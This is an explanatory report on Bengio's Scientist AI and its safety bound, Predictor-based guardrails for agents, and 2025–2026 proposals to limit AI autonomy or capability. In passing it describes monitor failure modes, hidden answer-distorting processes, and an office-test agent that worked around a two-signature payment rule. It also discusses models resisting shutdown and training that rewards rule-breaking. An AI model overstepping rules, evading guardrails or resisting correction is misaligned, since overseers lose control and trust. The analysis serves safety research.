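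The argument therefore depends on the sizes of *R* and *C*. The paper illustrates why *R* might be tiny with the example of a Predictor guarding a mental-health chatbot. To do severe harm to 100 users, the chatbot might need the Predictor to misjudge 100 messages to each of them, or 10,000 in total. If 1% of Predictors in a band would make any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all of them would be 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10^−20,000.

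However, a neural network's errors are rarely independent. A Predictor that had wrongly learned that flattery is harmless could misjudge all 10,000 messages for the same reason. If 1% of Predictors had learned this, *R* would be about 0.01, and the bound would be useless once *C* reached 100. The authors say that the theorem does not assume independence and that the figure is only illustrative. Apart from that figure, they offer structural arguments for a small *R* but no measurement.

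The case for a small *C* rests on consequence-invariance. This training has no signal that favors Predictors for bringing about a particular outcome, whereas reinforcement learning could search for such a Predictor. Dangerous Predictors could still become more common by accident if they shared some feature that training favors.

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The harm requires many coordinated errors or very large ones | A single mistaken answer is enough |
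| Dangerous Predictors are rare at every level of loss | One false belief causes thousands of related errors |
| Training does not concentrate on them | They share a feature that lowers the loss |
| Training includes enough questions about harm | Errors on those questions barely affect the loss |
| A perfect Predictor would be safe behind the guardrail | Many small, acceptable risks add up to a large one |
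| Nobody has chosen the data or starting probabilities to steer the results | Someone plants misleading records |

The bound also measures danger by the Bayesian target's estimates, since nobody knows the true probabilities. If the data contain no sign that C causes cancer after 20 years, a Predictor can match the target and still approve a harmful drug.

Nobody can calculate *R* or *C* directly. Researchers could train many Predictors from different random starts and search each band for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that dangerous Predictors are rare. The search might miss some, however, so it could not prove the claim even if it found none.

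The paper also offers a simpler result for readers who doubt the claim about *C*. With unlimited computation, the Predictor approaches the Bayesian target, so it becomes safe if the target is safe. This formalizes the 2025 proposal's claim that more computing power would make Scientist AI safer. The result doesn't show how much computing power is enough, and a partly trained system could be dangerous before reaching that point.

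A model might also have learned information that its answers leave out. Getting a model to report such information is the problem of "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK). Bengio has said that the system may withhold knowledge but won't lie, according to a summary of his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*. The 2026 paper is more cautious, and says that a hidden process that distorts answers about safety remains a concern. It gives the same reasons for expecting such a process to be rare as for expecting *R* and *C* to be small.

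### Whether outside code can do the acting

The main practical objection to Scientist AI is that useful AI must run experiments, search databases and use software, and a system that only answers questions might lose customers to one that finishes the job. Bengio and his coauthors accepted in 2025 that competition between companies and countries favors more autonomous AI. They saw international coordination as the only solution, and hoped coordination would be easier if people could get many of AI's benefits without agents.

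In 2026, Bengio and colleagues replied that the part of a system that acts can be separate from the part that predicts. Ordinary code can call the Predictor, run a search or order a test, then pass the results through contextualization and query the Predictor again. For example, the code could use the Predictor to compare how much two laboratory tests would reveal about C. If one would move the 59% to either 95% or 7%, and the other to either 62% or 55%, the code orders the first. This lets it choose informative experiments without reinforcement learning, which answers part of Gwern's argument that systems learn better by acting.

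The reply works well for this kind of research, where the aim is to answer a question and each experiment takes days in a laboratory. It works less well when the aim is to change something. The same code could repeatedly query the predictor for the action most likely to double a company's profits, then carry out that action. Tallinn described this loop to Karnofsky in 2011, and the 2025 proposal warned that someone could build it with Scientist AI. The goal would at least be assigned and written in readable code, but the system would be an agent, with all the usual ways of pursuing a goal too hard.

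Searching for good plans also makes the Predictor's mistakes more dangerous. Suppose it underestimates the harm from one dangerous plan in 10,000 so badly that the plan passes the guardrail. If the code searches through a million dangerous plans for any that pass, it will find about 100. The errors don't need to be coordinated to be dangerous, because the search collects them. The safety bound doesn't resolve this, since the paper leaves the safety of agents built on the Predictor for later work. The paper also excludes deliberate misuse, honest mistakes and questions designed to trick the system.

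It is also unclear whether such an agent could compete. The authors argue that a good Predictor would keep all the information that an ordinary language model gets from the same text, but they haven't tested this. Even if they are right, the Predictor would match only a pre-trained model, and developers have made agents much better at long tasks by adding reinforcement learning after pre-training. Careful planning with an accurate Predictor might replace some of that training, but it would also need extra computation, because an agent that takes 300 steps would need at least 600 estimates of harm.

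*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the project neglects the consequences of success and would run into the same alignment failures as agentic AI. The objection is strongest for agents built around the Predictor, where an outside goal directs the search, and weaker for a system that only answers scientists' questions. The owner of such a system could still misuse its answers.

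### A guardrail for other companies' agents

Bengio now gives more attention to using Scientist AI alongside agents. He told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that he could have explained the idea better, because his talks had focused on safe oracles while "what the world is demanding and building are these agents that have goals". In the short term, he wants a Predictor to improve the monitors that companies already use to watch their agents. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* also describes a guardrail for existing models as the immediate goal and a new model as a later possibility.

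Using Scientist AI as a guardrail makes the commercial problem easier, since a company could keep its agent. But the agent would still have gone through reinforcement learning and might have goals of its own, so safety would depend on the guardrail catching them. At LawZero's launch, Bengio said that a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. He planned to demonstrate the method with open-source models, then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of the leading systems. A prototype adapted from an existing model would be an imperfect test of the formal design, which starts from random weights and uses only rewritten data.

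LawZero started in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic donors. It has since received CAN$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). In July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the main components at scale.

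LawZero has published little experimental evidence. In late November 2026, the only experiment on its research page tested whether existing language models can detect interference with their internal activity. The models, which had between 8 billion and 32 billion weights, could easily identify which sentence the researchers had disturbed. This result may bear on whether a model can detect that it is in training, but the experiment didn't test a Scientist AI. Fornasiere and colleagues write that they are evaluating each component at increasing scales, and that getting accurate answers about the effects of the system's own predictions remains an open problem. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes extending the design to agents as current research.

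Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. A useful trial would give LawZero's guardrail and an ordinary monitoring model the same records of agents' actions, and compare how many harmful actions each caught at the same rate of false alarms. The false alarm rate will largely determine whether the guardrail is practical for companies to use. If one action in 10,000 is harmful and the guardrail wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones, it will block about 100 harmless actions for every harmful one. Someone would then have to review the blocked actions, which would bring back much of the waiting that agents were supposed to eliminate.

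## 2025 to 2026: proposals to limit autonomy, generality or capability

Bengio's design would keep goals out of a system by changing how developers train it. Other proposals would restrict what developers may build, or how much a system may do on its own, however it was trained. These proposals differ mainly in whether they would limit autonomy, generality or capability.

### Aguirre's rule of two out of three

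Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the essay *Keep the Future Human* in March 2025. Its executive summary defines AGI as a system whose autonomy, generality and intelligence all match or exceed those of the most capable people. Aguirre uses "intelligence" to mean capability, or competence at mental tasks. He argues that the combination of all three makes people effective and would let machines replace them entirely.

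Aguirre would allow systems that are strong in at most two of the three properties (autonomy, generality and capability), and calls them Tool AI. This use of the term is broader than usual, since it includes self-driving cars, which act on their own. Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future* describes systems strong in only one property as the least worrying: an auction-bidding bot is autonomous, a small language model is general, and AlphaGo is capable. It says systems strong in two would need a lot of management. Aguirre compares a tool to a chainsaw, which can hurt people but isn't inherently unsafe the way a pet tiger is.

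The rule is harder to apply to coding agents. An agent that runs on a leading model is already general and capable, so its classification depends largely on its autonomy, which the user can change with a setting.

Aguirre proposes four kinds of regulation. Developers would have to report the computation they use to train and run models, and governments would cap the amount used for each. Developers of systems that combine all three properties would face strict liability, meaning they would pay for harm even if they had not been careless, while developers of more limited systems would get some protection from liability. Safety requirements would be stricter for riskier systems.

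The essay's worked example sets the caps at 10^27 calculations to train a model and 10^20 per second to run one. These caps would limit capability only roughly. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability threefold each year, a model that needs 9 × 10^27 calculations to train today would fit under the training cap in two years, so governments would have to keep lowering that cap.

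The cap on running a model might not restrict autonomy much. In OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run, the agents wrote about 130 billion word fragments in 88 hours, or 410,000 per second. If the model used a trillion weights per fragment and about two calculations per weight, the writing took roughly 8 × 10^17 calculations per second, less than 1% of the cap. Reading one another's messages added to that total, but 10,000 unsupervised agents could plausibly have stayed within the limit. The cap on training might still have prohibited the model.

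Liability would affect autonomy more directly, because a firm that must pay for its customers' or suppliers' losses has more reason to keep a human review that protects them. But a company can't pay for a disaster that costs more than it is worth, which is one reason to have caps as well.

Aguirre also wants the US government to fund an "Apollo project" for trustworthy AI. The project would develop security features built into chips, ways to prove that a system has a working off-switch, and tools for rewriting existing software so that its security can be proved. It would also use AI to speed up science.

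### What such tools would keep

Aguirre writes that by stopping short of AGI "we may lose surprisingly little". Much of the evidence so far supports this. AlphaFold and GraphCast are narrow, and the measured gains in customer support and writing came from assistants whose output a person could read before using it. Microsoft's diagnostic system could advise physicians without treating patients itself.

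It is less clear whether limits on autonomy would allow delegated work. By the rough calculation for GDPval, a professional who checked every finished result could still save 3.9 hours on a seven-hour task, though the agent would do most of the work unwatched. Aguirre wants people "deeply and centrally involved", with no important decisions left to the AI. That might allow an agent to draft a report overnight, but it is hard to reconcile with 88 hours of mathematics in which nobody approved the individual steps.

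All these gains come from existing systems, so they can't show how much more AGI would add. Aguirre argues that scientists with powerful tools could do most of what people want from AGI, but he concedes that cures for diseases would take longer.

### Limiting autonomy

Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face object to full autonomy whether or not a system is general. Their paper, *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), grades systems by how much the model controls the program around it. At the lowest level, the program displays the model's output. At higher levels, the model determines which branch of the program runs, which function it calls, or whether it continues. At the highest level, the model writes and runs new code.

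Mitchell and colleagues weighed the benefits and risks at each level of autonomy and concluded that the risks to people grow as users give up control. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews went to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the mistake.

The example is a good argument for human control when an error could be catastrophic, but a weaker one for a program that sends meeting reminders. The scale also doesn't measure supervision directly. Claude Code writes and runs new code even when a user approves every command, so banning everything at the scale's top level would ban a popular product in its most cautious setting. A ban on running new code without human limits would be narrower and closer to the paper's concern about people giving up control.

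Microsoft's draft code of conduct, published in September 2026, focuses on what an agent does when its task conflicts with its instructions. Gibson (2026) reports in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* that models may not resist correction or shutdown. They also may not expand the goals an operator gives them, and any agents they delegate work to must follow limits at least as strict. The code therefore allows autonomy within an assigned task but prohibits independent goals.

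THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that under Microsoft's draft code, a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Under this rule, the agent in the office test should have left the grant unpaid, however many reminders it got, because the payment needed two signatures and had only one.

Training a model to stop rather than break a rule is harder than writing the rule. Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026) reports that Microsoft's models must treat any violation as a failure. Suppose a finished task scores 1, while stopping and getting caught in a violation both score 0. If the grader catches 90% of violations, finishing the task by breaking the rule still scores 0.1 on average, so training favors it over stopping. Developers could score an honest stop at 0.2 instead,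 but the model would then score higher by giving up on any task it had less than a 20% chance of finishing properly.

Microsoft has not tested the draft in this way. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Microsoft’s New AI Rules Say Models Must Never Resist Human Shutdown* that the company won't train its current models on the document and plans to start using it in 2027. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, has said of AI in general that "if we can’t align it we should not build it", according to The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line on how much control AI should have* (2026).

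On November 30, 2026, the UK Prime Minister's Office published *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, in which Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that people must always keep control of AI. He wants to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

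"Control" could mean approving each step, setting the goal, or being able to stop the system. Requiring approval for each step would rule out most agents, while requiring only an off-switch would allow thousands of them to run unsupervised. An off-switch is useful only if someone notices in time that the system needs stopping, and nobody could have read everything that OpenAI's agents wrote during the Navier–Stokes run.

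### Limiting capability

On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a laboratory would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

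Their suggested yardstick, from OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. It is calculated from the same error that developers reduce in pre-training:

perplexity = exp(average of −log *p*),

where *p* is the probability the model gave to each true next fragment. A model that always gives the true fragment a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Lower is better.

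Perplexity takes little computation to measure, and researchers can measure it before anyone turns a model into a product, but it doesn't show when a model passes human ability at useful work. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even small language models predicted text better than people, though those models could do very little of people's work.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, published the company's own perplexity figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) and offered to collaborate. Kaplan argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push laboratories toward more reinforcement learning.

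The criticism that perplexity misses some abilities is hard to answer. Reinforcement learning made Xiaomi's model better at software work by rewarding it for finishing tasks, not for predicting existing text better. A laboratory at its perplexity limit could keep making its agents more capable this way. This would expand the kind of training most suspected of producing independent goals, while the limit held back pure predictors such as Scientist AI. Adding tests of long tasks would help, though laboratories could also train for those tests.

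Few proposals would limit generality alone. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues come closest by proposing that researchers stop treating AGI as the field's main goal, but this would not prevent anyone from building a general model.

### Strengthening institutions instead

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan would focus less on restricting AI systems and more on preparing society for them. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society enormously without being treated as a separate species.

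Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but think the speed of human and organizational change will determine how quickly AI has effects. They criticize AI executives for ignoring such bottlenecks, and say some of the industry's strongest critics make the same mistake by focusing on slowing capability improvements. They also object to treating existing institutions as fixed, and cite resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

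They want resilience to become central to managing AI risks, because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available. For the firm with the invoices, resilience could mean that its bank delays unusual payments and can recall mistaken ones. This would limit the damage from a faulty agent, a careless clerk or a thief, and nobody would have to decide how autonomous the software was. Resilience offers less protection against a failure too large or sudden for anyone to respond in time.

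| Proposal | What it would mainly limit | Consequence for a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | The combination of all three properties | At least one must stay below a high level |
| Mitchell and colleagues | Autonomy | People must keep some control over what it runs |
| Microsoft's draft code | Independent goals, and actions outside the rules | It must stop if it can't finish within the rules |
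| OpenAI | Capability | Its model must stay below the agreed level until safeguards are adequate |
| UK | Loss of human control | Depends on what "control" means |
| Kapoor and colleagues | Damage, more than any property of AI | Organizations must be ready for its failures |

### A tool that becomes an agent

Aguirre would allow a highly capable, general system that only answers questions. But a short loop of ordinary code can turn such a system into an agent, and the loop is too simple to ban effectively.

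The best reply is that a reliable agent needs more than the loop, as AutoGPT's failures showed. Regulators could restrict the training that has since made models better at long tasks. A company that runs a model on its own computers can also watch for customers who use it as an unsupervised agent and end their access.

This works only while the company controls the model. Once it publishes the weights, anyone can add the loop, continue the training and remove the safeguards. Aguirre therefore wants strong restrictions on releasing powerful models, which would also make people who use open models more dependent on large companies. The reply also becomes weaker as tools improve, because a model that makes fewer mistakes can finish more steps even without special training.

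### Rivals who don't comply

A country that limits its own AI might fall behind one that doesn't. Aguirre answers that a race to AGI only determines "which nation superintelligence gets first", because the winner would lose control of the AGI.

Suppose a country gains 100 if it builds AGI first and keeps control, and loses 1,000 if control is lost. Unless it is at least 91% sure of keeping control, it is better off if nobody builds AGI. But if it expects a rival to go ahead anyway, staying out won't prevent the loss, so it may still decide to race. Even if both sides agree about the danger, each therefore needs to be able to check that the other has stopped.

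Governments could enforce capability limits through the supply chain, because large training runs need specialized chips that few companies make. Autonomy limits are much harder to verify across borders, since a company can remove approval requirements without buying more chips. OpenAI's plan for an agreement among laboratories would need a similar way to verify compliance, and it would not bind a laboratory that refused to join.

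### Measuring autonomy

A limit on autonomy also has to define autonomy. A clerk who approves 200 payments a day without reading them is formally in control but has little influence over them. A programmer who approves nothing in advance may still be watching closely and ready to interrupt.

Regulators can avoid some of this difficulty by limiting what a system is allowed to do. American stockbrokers, for example, must have automatic controls that block orders above preset limits. Knight Capital, the trading firm whose software failed in 2012, later paid $12 million to settle charges that it had violated this rule. The rule restricts how much damage a program can do before someone steps in, without requiring a person to approve each trade, which would be impossible at the speed of automated trading.

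Aguirre wants guarantees of this kind to include a number for the chance of failure and a reason to believe it. Testing can supply the number only for fairly common failures. To be 95% confident that an agent breaks a rule in fewer than one run in 10,000, a company needs about 30,000 test runs without a violation, and the tests must resemble real use. It is far easier to prove that ordinary code will reject any payment over $1,000, whatever the model requests. An agent could still make many bad payments of $900, so the code also needs to cap the daily total.

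### Benefits delayed or lost

Aguirre argues that waiting for AGI is safer than rushing, because nearly everyone can still enjoy its benefits later. This leaves out the people who die in the meantime, about 60 million a year, some of them from diseases that faster research might have cured.

Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on how much risk it removes. If each year of delay forfeits 1% of the eventual benefits, a five-year wait is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of losing everything by more than five percentage points. People who think the danger is small, or that a delay wouldn't reduce it, can reasonably oppose waiting.

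The delay may also be shorter than it seems, because AI is only one constraint on progress. Suppose a new drug takes four years to discover and eight to test. Tools that make discovery four times faster cut the total from 12 years to 9, while an AGI that makes it ten times faster cuts it to 8.4. Keeping to tools would delay the drug by about seven months, whereas halving the testing time would bring it forward by four years. This supports Kapoor and colleagues, who ask whether drug trials could be faster and what prevents more testing by computer simulation. However, the example leaves out that an AGI might also find drugs that people with tools would miss, or design better trials.

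### Rules that already restrict autonomy

Today's laws restricting autonomy mostly apply to particular fields. Since 2018, the EU's data protection law has given people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on them, with exceptions such as explicit consent. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a company's automated credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily, so adding a token human decision doesn't always satisfy the law. California requires separate permits for testing self-driving cars with and without a safety driver.

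The EU's AI Act goes further, requiring developers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, to design them so that people can oversee and stop them. For some uses of remote biometric identification, two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027. Most coding and office agents could still work without step-by-step approval under these rules.

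Company rules are easier to change. Claude Code requires approval by default, but users can turn that off. Microsoft's code is still a draft, and OpenAI has proposed limits, but there is no agreed way to measure them. In Britain, Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026).
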